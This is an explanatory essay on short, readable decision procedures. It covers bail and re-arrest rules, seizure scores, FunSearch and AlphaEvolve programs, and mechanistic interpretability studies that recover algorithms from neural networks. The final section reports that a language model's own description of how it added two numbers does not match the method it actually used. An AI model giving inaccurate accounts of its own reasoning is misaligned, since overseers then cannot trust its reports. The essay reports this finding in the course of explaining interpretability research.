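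Neither result is impressive, since predicting "no" for everybody would be right about 54% of the time. The comparison shows that the other 130 or so questions didn't make COMPAS noticeably better at this task.

The list is also easier to argue about because anyone can see that it predicts a new charge for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 40-year-old with three prior offences. Both the list and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges more often for black defendants than for white ones. The list doesn't use race, so readers can look for the cause in age and criminal record. Angelino and colleagues point out that black defendants in these data were younger on average and had longer records. That doesn't settle whether the list is fair, but people can see all of it when they discuss the question.

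### Copying the decisions of magistrates

The recorded outcome can also be a person's decision. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates could release a defendant on a personal bond, with nothing to pay in advance, or require cash bail. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for small decision trees that reproduced the magistrate's decisions from facts such as age, pending cases and earlier warrants.

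For each magistrate, the researchers' software lists every small tree that is about as accurate as the best one. Statisticians call such a collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. One magistrate's set contained 1,188 trees and another's contained 40. The researchers called a case unexplainable if every tree in the magistrate's set got it wrong. The share of unexplainable cases ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates.

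After they set those cases aside, trees at most five questions deep matched between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21. These figures are less impressive given that the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, so always refusing would match that share without setting any cases aside. With every case included, the best trees matched between 60% and 99% of each magistrate's decisions.

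The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of the unexplainable cases and traced each one to an error in the data, charges against the defendant in another county, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned that the database had no column for. A longer tree fitted to the same columns would not have fixed any of these problems.

A rule that copies a magistrate's decisions also copies the magistrate's mistakes. The trees differed so much between magistrates that similar defendants got the same decision from two of them only about 55% of the time. A court that wanted a single rule would have to choose which magistrate to copy, or fit the rule to what defendants did after their release.

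### Rounding an ordinary regression

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, took the second approach, with a method that needs only basic statistics. They call it select-regress-and-round:

1. Select a few inputs. For bail, they chose the defendant's age and the number of court dates the defendant had missed before, which people already knew to be good predictors.
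2. Fit a logistic regression, a standard model that gives each input a weight and turns the total into a probability.
3. Multiply all the weights by the same number, so that the largest becomes 10, and round each to the nearest whole number. If the largest weight is 1.5, for example, a weight of 0.9 becomes 6.

From about 55,000 past cases in a large American city, they got these points:

| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
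|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

One possible rule is to release defendants without bail if their total is below 10.5. A 24-year-old who has missed one court date has 12 points and must pay bail, while a 35-year-old with the same history has 8 and is released without bail.

A reader can shorten the table further. The rule requires bail from people under 26 who have missed any court date, people aged 26 to 30 who have missed at least two, and people aged 31 to 50 who have missed at least three. It releases everybody else, including a 60-year-old who has missed ten. A judge might well object to that release, and could discover it in a few minutes without applying the rule to any cases.

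Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 84% of defendants, while the judges had released 69%. The share of all defendants who missed a later court date would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used 64 inputs and 1,000 trees and did almost exactly as well as the points. For nearly every judge with at least 1,000 cases, some cut-off on the points would have released more people and led to fewer missed dates.

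When a judge required bail and the rule would not have, nobody knows whether the defendant would have come back if released. To compare the rule with the judges, Jung and colleagues estimated these outcomes with a statistical model of how similar defendants behaved. If the judges had noticed warning signs that aren't in the records, the model would make the rule look too good. The researchers tested their findings under different assumptions about how strong such hidden information might be and concluded that they held up, but only a trial in a real court could confirm the numbers.

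Rounding can do more damage than it did here. Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with several rounding methods on scores that use at most five inputs. One of these methods scales up the weights before rounding them, as select-regress-and-round does. "Calibration error" is the average gap between the predicted risk and what happened.

| Task | AUC, rounded | AUC, RiskSLIM | Calibration error, rounded | Calibration error, RiskSLIM |
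|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest after prison | 0.692 | 0.699 | 24.2% | 2.4% |
| Income over $50,000 | 0.813 | 0.854 | 19.5% | 2.6% |
| Spam email | 0.875 | 0.928 | 29.5% | 11.7% |

For re-arrest, both methods ranked people in nearly the same order, but the rounded score's percentages were badly wrong because the risk formula uses the size of the total. Doubling every weight, for example, leaves the order unchanged but raises a predicted risk of 73% to 88%. This doesn't affect the bail rule, which only compares a total with a cut-off, but it matters a lot for a seizure score, because doctors choose treatments by the percentage. Adjusting the percentages afterwards helped, but couldn't correct a score in which people with more points sometimes had a lower actual risk.

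If a method rounds weights without first multiplying them, small weights become zero. In a test on telephone marketing data, every weight became zero, so the resulting score gave all 41,188 customers the same 11.9% chance of opening a bank account.

### Programs written by language models

Scoring systems and rule lists have a fixed form, and the computer only fills in the details. A language model can write a procedure of any form, though it often writes one that doesn't work. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, deals with this by testing everything. A person supplies a program with one function left for the model to improve, and an evaluator, which runs a program and gives it a score. FunSearch then repeats these steps, up to millions of times:

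1. Pick a few of the best programs so far and put them in a prompt.
2. Ask the language model for a better version.
3. Run the new version and score it. Discard it if it fails, and otherwise save it for later prompts.

One of FunSearch's tasks was to pack items into boxes as they arrive, using as few boxes as possible. The usual rule, called best fit, puts each item in the fullest box that still has room for it. FunSearch found short rules that used fewer boxes on standard tests. One of them is given below in words, with *i* for the item's size and *b* for a box's free space.

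1. Give every box with enough room 1,000 − *b*(*b* − *i*) points.
2. Take the box with the least free space. Multiply its points by *i*, then subtract (*b* − *i*)⁴.
3. Put the item in the box with the most points.

Suppose an item of size 10 arrives and two boxes have room, with free spaces of 12 and 30. The first box gets 1,000 − 24 = 976 points, which becomes 9,760 and then 9,744. The second gets 1,000 − 600 = 400, so the item goes in the first box, as it would under best fit. If the free spaces are 20 and 30, the first box gets 800 points, which becomes 8,000, and subtracting 10⁴ leaves −2,000. The second box still gets 400, so the item goes there. Under this rule, an item goes in the tightest box only when the fit is very close, which avoids leaving gaps that later items are unlikely to fill.

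This rule is a white-box algorithm under almost any limits. Reading it shows that its choices depend on the units, because the number 1,000 is fixed. This dependence could easily go unnoticed in test scores. If someone measures the first example in millimetres instead of centimetres, the item has size 100 and the free spaces are 120 and 300. The first box then gets −300,000 points and the second −59,000, so the same item goes in the other box. A full statement of the rule must therefore include the range of sizes it is meant for.

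Other discovered programs are short but take a long time to run. In the card game Set, players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in each of four features. A collection without such a trio can have at most 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians also study versions with more features. For eight features, the largest trio-free collection they had found had 496 cards, and a program from FunSearch built one with 512. The program gives every possible card a priority, then adds cards in that order whenever they don't complete a trio. With eight features there are 6,561 cards. At a minute per card, a person would need about 14 eight-hour days to work out the priorities, and would still have to check for trios.

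AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, can rewrite whole programs instead of one function. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when a well-known method from 1969 is applied twice. The written procedure is longer than the calculation it describes, because each multiplication needs a line specifying which entries to combine and where the product goes. The complete recipe is a table of up to 2,304 numbers, many of them zero.

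AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule calculates the share of a machine's free processor capacity and the share of its free memory that a job would use, then combines the two in one line of arithmetic. Google says the rule recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. The company chose it over a neural network partly because engineers can read the rule, predict what it will do and fix it if it goes wrong.

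These programs support the commenter's suggestion to Barnett that people might be able to follow a better procedure than any they could have thought of themselves.

There is no guarantee that these programs will be readable. FunSearch gives some preference to shorter programs, but neither system has limits like the ones for the clinic. To get a rule for the volunteers, someone would have to make the evaluator reject any program over 500 words or 40 steps. They would also have to keep some patients out of the evaluator's test cases. Otherwise a program could do well by containing the answers for the patients it was tested on, like the charity's table of coin tosses.

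### What brevity costs in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, who co-developed RiskSLIM and CORELS, has long argued that people accept black boxes for important decisions without checking whether they need them. When the data are a table whose columns have clear meanings, such as age or number of arrests, she expects that a short model will often be about as accurate as a black box.

Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr give a reason why a simple model can be about as accurate as a complex one. If two people with identical records can have different outcomes, no model can predict both of them correctly. Extra detail in a model then mostly fits accidents in the data, and many different models end up about equally accurate. The larger that set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. As a quick check, they suggest fitting several very different kinds of model. If all of them do about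 equally well, the set is probably large and it is worth searching for a short model.

The Florida data pass this check. Angelino and colleagues tried eight other learning methods, including random forests, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy among them. Jung and colleagues also tested their rounded rules on 22 public data sets and found them competitive with leading methods in many cases. This result is especially useful because it comes from a separate group. Rudin co-wrote the studies of risk scores, re-arrest, seizures and magistrates, so they are less independent than their range of subjects suggests.

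The argument is weaker where outcomes are not noisy. People rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat, so a model can gain much more from extra detail. Unlike a person's age, the brightness of one pixel also means almost nothing until it is combined with hundreds of others, and sound data has the same problem. Rudin works on more interpretable neural networks for such tasks, and doesn't claim that a procedure that fits on an index card can replace an image classifier.

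Text is partly an exception, because single words have meaning. RiskSLIM's spam score counts how often five terms appear in an email, with the dollar sign, "remove" and "free" raising the score and "HP" and "George" lowering it. Its AUC is a respectable 0.928, but its percentages were the least accurate of the six in Ustun and Rudin's tests. A reader can also see why the score would fail elsewhere, since the emails came from Hewlett-Packard, where one of the people who collected them was called George. A large network trained on the same emails could easily have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

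Complex models can also do best on tables. In 2025 a paper in *Nature* described TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. On data sets of up to 10,000 rows, it beat carefully tuned combinations of decision trees, which had been the strongest standard methods. This doesn't show how much worse a short rule would do on any one of those tables, and the difference could be nothing or a lot. Anyone choosing between the two can measure the difference, as the doctors did with the 21-input seizure model.

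Several of the successful short scores use images or signals, but a person does the difficult part, which is interpreting them. Ustun and Rudin's score for breast cancer subtracts two points if a lump on the scan has a clearly defined edge, and someone trained to read mammograms has to decide whether it does. The score starts from such judgements, so it is not evidence that a short procedure can recognise a lump.

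### What the short text leaves out

2HELPS2B fits on an index card, but the card leaves out part of the procedure. To give the two points for brief bursts, the reader has to recognise a rhythm of at least six evenly spaced waves, faster than four a second, that lasts between half a second and ten seconds, and rule out harmless variants. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a general neurologist read every recording and an epilepsy specialist reviewed it. In the original study, everyone who entered data had to take a course on the patterns and pass an exam. 2HELPS2B is a white-box algorithm for these people, but not for the clinic's volunteers, even though the volunteers could add up the points.

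A small omission in the wording of a procedure can change its result. The 2017 paper gives a point for any of five repeating patterns that occur more than twice a second. The 2020 paper excludes one of the five, a slow wave that appears on both sides of the brain together, and says that the original study did the same, so the 2017 wording seems to have left out an exception. A patient whose only finding is that wave gets one point under the 2017 wording and none under the 2020 wording, which lowers the predicted risk from 12% to under 5% and the recommended monitoring from 12 hours to one.

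The re-arrest list has a similar gap. Angelino and colleagues describe one of its inputs as prior convictions in one place and as past crimes in another, so someone with four arrests and one conviction could get either answer. They also sorted ages into bands before running CORELS, which could choose among the bands but not move their edges. The cut at 22 therefore partly reflects the researchers' choice. Anyone who checks such a rule needs to know which numbers came from the data and which came from how the researchers prepared it.

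Rules can also change when the data change slightly. The longer list that CORELS found in three of its ten searches has an extra rule, which predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. For a 24-year-old with two prior offences, the longer list predicts a new charge and the shorter one does not, though the two are about equally accurate. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, measure stability as twice the number of shared rules, divided by the total number of rules in both lists. Leaving out the final "everyone else" rule, the lists have three and four rules and share three, which gives 6/7, or 0.86. Their measure is meant for two separate samples, but any two of the ten searches used mostly the same people, so lists from separate samples would probably agree less.

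An unstable list is a poor guide to what causes re-arrest, because a slightly different sample would have produced a different list. It can still be a good rule to use. *FasterRisk* (2022), a later method for fitting scoring systems, returns a collection of good scores so that people can choose among them. A hospital could pick the one whose inputs its staff find easiest to judge.

A score may also stop working in a new setting. Hsiao and colleagues used 2HELPS2B on routine EEGs of about half an hour in a Taiwanese intensive care unit, and seizures still became more common as the score rose. A different points score, for patients with inflammation of the brain, did badly in Europe, where its basic version had an AUC of only 0.62, according to *International evaluation of the SEIZUre Risk in Encephalitis (SEIZURE) score*. A reader could not have predicted from the text of the two scores which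 one would keep working in a new setting.

Even a complete and public rule can go wrong when people fill in the inputs. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, has only nine factors, and its workings are public. Angelino and colleagues note that officials have nevertheless miscalculated it in serious criminal cases, leading to a lawsuit.

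## Recovering an algorithm from a trained network

Someone who wants a short procedure for a task can try to get one out of a network already trained to do it. The easiest way is to fit a simple model, called a proxy model, to the network's outputs. The proxy usually gives the same answers as the network, but it may reach them in a completely different way. Finding and stating the steps the network itself carries out is much harder. So far researchers have done this for small networks and for small parts of larger ones.

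### Trees that imitate a network

Researchers have fitted decision trees to the outputs of finished networks since the 1990s. A complicated network usually needs a large tree, though, and a large tree isn't a white-box algorithm. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, therefore changed how the network learns, so that a small tree would be enough. Training normally makes the network's errors as small as possible. Their method, tree regularization, makes this sum as small as possible instead:

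errors on the examples + λ × average path length

To find the average path length, the software fits a tree to the network's current yes-or-no predictions and counts the questions on each example's path through the tree. Suppose the first question is whether a patient's breathing rate is above 25, and the answer settles the prediction for 80 of 100 patients. The other 20 need a second question. That makes 120 questions in total, so the average path length is 1.2. The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter path. Wu and colleagues chose this measure over the total number of questions in the tree because they cared about the work of making one prediction.

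Training lowers the sum by changing each weight slightly in whichever direction helps. This doesn't work directly with a tree, because a slight change to one weight usually leaves the tree unchanged. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network, which takes all the main network's weights as input and estimates the average path length. They trained it on sets of weights for which they had already fitted a tree and counted the questions. Some of these sets came from earlier stages of the main network's training, and others were random. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so they could use it to train the main network. The method took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

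Wu and colleagues ran one of their tests on hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The network predicted five outcomes from 35 measurements and had about 13,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes. On new patients, the tree agreed with the network in 90% of predictions about who would need a ventilator, but in only 81% of predictions about who would die in hospital. Agreement ranged from 81% to 93% across the twelve prediction tasks for which they give figures.

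A doctor who read the trees thought the ventilator tree was sensible because its questions were about breathing. The tree for deaths looked odd because it predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for others who had it. The researchers wondered what the records had left out. But the tree and the network disagreed 19% of the time, so an odd prediction might come from the tree alone, and someone would have to run the network on such patients to find out.

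Wu and colleagues also report that their networks predicted better than ordinary decision trees with equally short paths. But a person who works through the imitating tree by hand gets the tree's predictions, which can differ from the network's. For cases where one tree imitates a network badly, Wu and Parbhoo (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, train the network to match several small trees, each for a group of cases defined in advance by people. In both versions, the trees describe only which answers the network gives, not the multiplications and additions that produce them.

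### Adding 70 and 60 on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out by hand how a network does addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers start again from 0 after 112, much as they do on a clock. To add 70 and 60, a person gets 130 and subtracts 113, which leaves 17.

The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of items, and its attention layers copy information from one position to another. The network had about 227,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes. It learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised them, but after about 10,000 passes through the examples it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

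Nanda and colleagues found that values inside the network rise and fall in regular waves as an input goes from 0 to 112. The network relies on just five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the whole range. One can picture each frequency as a circle with 113 marks. At frequency 14, each number sits 14 marks further round than the one before.

- 70 is at 70 × 14 = 980 marks, which is eight full turns and 76 marks.
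- 60 is at 60 × 14 = 840 marks, which is seven full turns and 49 marks.
- Together they come to 125 marks, which is one full turn and 12 marks.
- 17 is at 17 × 14 = 238 marks, which is two full turns and also 12 marks.

Full turns make no difference to a position on the circle, so the network never has to subtract 113. It doesn't add the marks directly either. It stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry:

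1. Convert the inputs. For 70 the cosine is −0.468 and the sine is −0.884. For 60 they are −0.914 and 0.405.
2. Find the cosine of the combined position, which is cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. Here that is (−0.468 × −0.914) − (−0.884 × 0.405) = 0.786. A similar formula gives the sine, 0.619.
3. Compare the combined position with the position of every possible answer from 0 to 112, again by multiplying cosines and sines. The result is 1 if the two positions are the same and less than 1 if they differ.
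4. Do the same at the other four frequencies, add up the results for each answer, and choose the answer with the highest total.

These are the results for three of the 113 possible answers, if all five frequencies count equally (in the network, some count a little more than others):

| Frequency | 17 | 18 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1.000 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
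| 42 | 1.000 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5.000 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

At frequency 14 alone, 25 scores almost as high as 17, because eight steps of 14 marks make 112, one mark short of a full turn. A slight imprecision in the network's calculations could easily put 25 ahead. At frequency 35, 17 and 25 are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so the total score separates them clearly.

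This method, including a table of cosines and sines, can be written on a page or two. Running it by hand takes 20 multiplications to combine the inputs and 1,130 to compare the result with every possible answer. At ten seconds each, the multiplications take more than three hours, while adding the inputs and subtracting 113 if necessary takes a few seconds. Whether the network's method is a white-box algorithm therefore depends on the limit on running time. The faster method could meet a stricter limit, but it is a different algorithm with the same outputs.

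The statement leaves a little of the network unexplained. Of the 512 units in the main layer, 433 closely follow a formula with a single frequency, and 79 do not. The five waves account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The remaining 5% seems to do nothing useful, because the network performed slightly better when Nanda and colleagues removed it. They reduced a network of about 227,000 weights to a short text, but this took a great deal of manual work, and the task was simple enough for children.

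Other researchers have since found the same method in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures (*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, 2026). But different training settings can produce networks that add in different ways, according to work reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

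Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number looked much less readable, because they seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. To multiply 2 by 6, which are the second and third powers, one adds the exponents 2 and 3 and takes the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. In this order, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding positions on a circle. A network can therefore look unreadable simply because nobody has found the right way to describe it.

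### Turning networks into code automatically

Filan hoped for tools that would write the pseudocode for a network. An early tool of this kind was MIPS, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Opening the AI black box*. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS goes through four stages:

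1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one it can find that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify the weights without changing the outputs. Many different sets of weights do the same calculation, and training usually ends with a messy one.
3. Run the network on many inputs and group similar hidden states. When the task was to add binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight groups. These stood for the four combinations of two facts: whether the digit to write is 0 or 1, and whether there is a 1 to carry.
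4. List how each input moves the network from one group to another, and search for the shortest formulas that reproduce the list.

For binary addition, MIPS produced a short Python program. In each column, the program adds the two digits and the carry, writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than one. This is the method people learn at school, and MIPS found it without being given any human-written code. Michaud and colleagues used a program-checking tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

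MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 from examples alone but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The tasks were easy, and Michaud and colleagues had already dropped any that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. The networks were also tiny. For 16 of the tasks, they needed a hidden state of only one number, and none needed more than 81. In some of the failures, no formula fitted the list because a few entries were wrong. In others, such as finding the most common digit, the network stored information as continuous values that didn't fall into groups.

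Automatic extraction doesn't guarantee readable code. One task was to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplifying stage, MIPS produced a program that repeatedly mixes five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483. With that stage, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them. The two programs have about the same number of lines, but most readers could explain only the second.

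*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a specially designed transformer. Each attention unit learns to fetch one number from one place, and each of the other units does a small calculation, usually on two numbers. Software can therefore find a formula for each unit separately. The method did about as well as MIPS on the tasks both were tested on, and it can also handle continuous quantities.

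### Programs in the form of a transformer

A program is easier to match to a network if its operations resemble the network's parts. In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed a programming language, RASP, for this purpose. A transformer works on all positions in a sequence at once, so a RASP program can't go through a list one item at a time. To sort 5, 2, 8, it counts how many of the other numbers are smaller than each one, which gives 1, 0 and 2. These counts are the numbers' places in the sorted list, counting from 0. *TracrBench* (2024) points out that this way of sorting is natural in RASP, though programmers would consider it inefficient in an ordinary language.

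Two projects from 2023 connected such programs to real networks, in opposite directions. Tracr turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. As *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains, it converts the program's rules for matching positions into attention weights, and many of its other functions into look-up tables. The Transformer Programs project trains a transformer under strict constraints, then uses software to convert it into a program that people can read. In both cases a person can state the whole network, but only because the designers ensured this in advance.

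Tracr's networks became test cases for interpretability tools because the algorithm each one runs is already known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two later collections. One has 121 RASP programs that GPT-4 wrote, and the other has 86 programs and networks meant to resemble trained ones more closely than Tracr's do.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from small transformers with a standard design and ordinary training. The method first translates the whole network into a version of RASP, producing a nearly exact but very long program, and then removes every part that makes almost no difference to the outputs. One four-layer network had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Its first translation had 16,201,616 lines.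 The final program has three lines, which count how often each character appears and choose the one with the highest count.

Another network learned which symbols may come next in a string of nested brackets, at most four deep. Its program amounts to three rules:

- An opening bracket may come next if fewer than four brackets are still open.
- A closing bracket may come next if at least one is still open.
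- The string may end if none are open.

Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. By this standard, they succeeded on 17 of the 22 tasks where the network also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on. They failed on all six tasks where the network didn't work on longer inputs, perhaps because those networks relied on a complicated set of shortcuts that no short program can reproduce.

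The line counts understate the programs' length, because one line can refer to a large table or to a function that the software has fitted. For example, one line of the program for sorting numbers contains a fitted function, and the researchers worked out what it does by looking at sample inputs and outputs. A full statement of a program has to include these tables and functions.

AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's model Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays Breakout, without training it. Other AI agents received the weights and the rules of the game and translated the network back into Python. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a program that matches the network in every game state. Sol can't yet write a strong Breakout network itself.

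Astra's network is much easier to read than a trained one. Astra set only 4% of the weights, many of them to large values that switch a unit fully on or off. A network trained on the same game used nearly all its weights, and half of them were smaller than about 0.08.

### Networks with most of their weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made trained language models more like such hand-written networks. They trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, which left only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for a circuit, the smallest set of units that could do the task without the rest of the model. For equally good performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary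 model of similar quality.

One task was to close a Python string with the mark that opened it, either a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit finds the opening mark and repeats it, using 12 units and nine connections. One early unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention unit uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it, and the model outputs the matching mark.

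A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the opening brackets over all the text so far, rather than counting them, and chooses two if the average is above a cut-off. A reader can use this description to predict a mistake. A nested list with two opening brackets among 40 items of text has an average of 2/40 = 0.05, the same as a simple list with one bracket among 20 items, so no cut-off can be right for both. Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists, and the full model closed them with one bracket instead of two. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

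Each of these descriptions covers one behaviour, and nobody has described a whole model of this kind in the same way. The quotation circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its main parts and the rest of the model, and the others presumably matter for other text. The main parts of the bracket circuit have about 1,500 such connections. The researchers closely studied three circuits, which they picked because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

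Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They have begun training sparse models to mirror ordinary ones, hoping that a circuit in the sparse model will explain the ordinary model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines the remaining weights one at a time and reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of them, far more than in an ordinary model. A list of explained weights still isn't a procedure, but it begins to explain the connections that the circuits leave out.

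### How a language model subtracts 68 from 226

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and they don't seem to learn a single method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 and three other models. They found that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules.

When Llama 3 is given "226 − 68 =", one unit becomes active because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other units respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Together, the units can determine an answer that no single unit could. As a simplified illustration, suppose that one unit raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, a second raises those of numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a third raises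 those of numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The only number whose score all three raise is 158.

For each of the four basic arithmetic operations, Nikankin and colleagues picked the 3,200 most important units in the later layers and matched 91% of them to a type of rule. Switching off the units for one type of rule made the model worse mainly at the problems that type covers. When the model made mistakes, it had enough relevant rules, but they didn't raise the score of the right answer enough.

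Each rule is easy to state, but the whole procedure is long. At one line per unit and 50 lines to a page, subtraction alone would take 64 pages, and the list would still need to include how strongly each unit affects each answer. The researchers could not identify a pattern in the remaining 9% of the units. They also chose the types of rule themselves, so the model's own divisions may be different. The four models are several years old and treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might have learned something closer to the school method.

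A network that does a simple task well may not contain a simple algorithm for it. Subtraction has a white-box algorithm that fits on an index card, but studying Llama 3's weights more carefully won't reveal it, because the model uses a different method.

### A network of 432 weights

Even a very small network can be hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has worked longest on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A person can do this by crossing out the largest number and looking for the largest one left.

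ARC's standard is that an explanation should let people deduce how often the network is right without running it on examples. The smallest of these networks has 10 weights and takes lists of two numbers. ARC showed from the weights that this network compares the two numbers almost exactly, with an imbalance of about one part in 2,000, so it goes wrong only when they are nearly equal. This implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The next network has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands that network too.

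The next one that ARC studied closely has 432 weights. It takes lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, and ARC has not managed to explain it fully. Some parts are clear. Two of its 16 hidden units, for example, keep track of the largest number so far, ignoring negative numbers. Call their values *p* and *q*. When a new number *x* arrives, they change in this way:

- The new *p* is *p* + *q*.
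- The new *q* is *x* − (*p* + *q*), or zero if that is negative.

After the numbers 3 and 5, *p* is 3 and *q* is 2, so their sum is 5. If the next number is 4, *p* becomes 5 and *q* becomes 0, so the sum is still 5. If it is 9 instead, *p* becomes 5 and *q* becomes 4, so the sum is 9.

Three more units calculate how far the latest number falls below a maximum of this kind. One uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, and each of the other two leaves out one earlier number. Most of the other 11 units have many connections and can't be described so simply. Even for the five clear units, the formulas are approximate, and ARC hasn't worked out how the small errors add up. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to predict this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random lists.

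The network that Nanda and colleagues explained has about 500 times as many weights as the 432-weight network, so size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. In the larger network, hundreds of units repeat the same five waves. The smaller one has only 16 hidden units for a list of ten numbers, and probably has to use most of them for several purposes. The standards also differ, since Nanda and colleagues could set aside the 79 units that didn't fit, while ARC wants its explanation to account for the network's mistakes.

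ARC used what it learned from the clear units to design a network by hand. This network has 22 hidden units and is right 99% of the time. ARC's researchers can therefore state a better procedure than the trained network's, though they cannot state the one it uses.

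## Checking that the stated algorithm is the one the network runs

A short algorithm can give the same answers as a network and still not be the one the network runs. Suppose a hospital's network decides which patients a doctor should see at once, and someone fits a short rule to its decisions. The rule agrees with the network on 900 of 1,000 new patients. The other 100 decisions are unexplained, and they may be the most important ones. If the network marks exactly 100 of the patients as urgent, the rule "nobody is urgent" also agrees with it 900 times.

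An algorithm can match a network's output on every input and still not be the one the network runs. "Double the number and add two" and "add one and double the result" give the same answer for every number, so a network's answers can't show which one it uses. The difference matters to anyone who wants to repair the network or predict how it will fail.

There are several ways to check a stated algorithm against a network. From weakest to strongest, they are:

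1. *New inputs.* Compare the algorithm's answers with the network's on cases that nobody used to find the algorithm.
2. *Separating inputs.* Work out where rival algorithms would behave differently, and try the network there. OpenAI's researchers did this when they gave their model long nested lists.
3. *Intervention.* Change a quantity inside the network while it is running. The algorithm has to predict what this does to the output.
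4. *Replacement.* Take out part of the network, put the stated code in its place, and see whether the network still works.
5. *Proof.* Use the algorithm to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure, with much less work than trying every input.

### Claude's account of its own addition

Asking a language model how it got an answer is not a reliable way to check which algorithm it ran. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two routes that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses in parallel to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Claude's answer.

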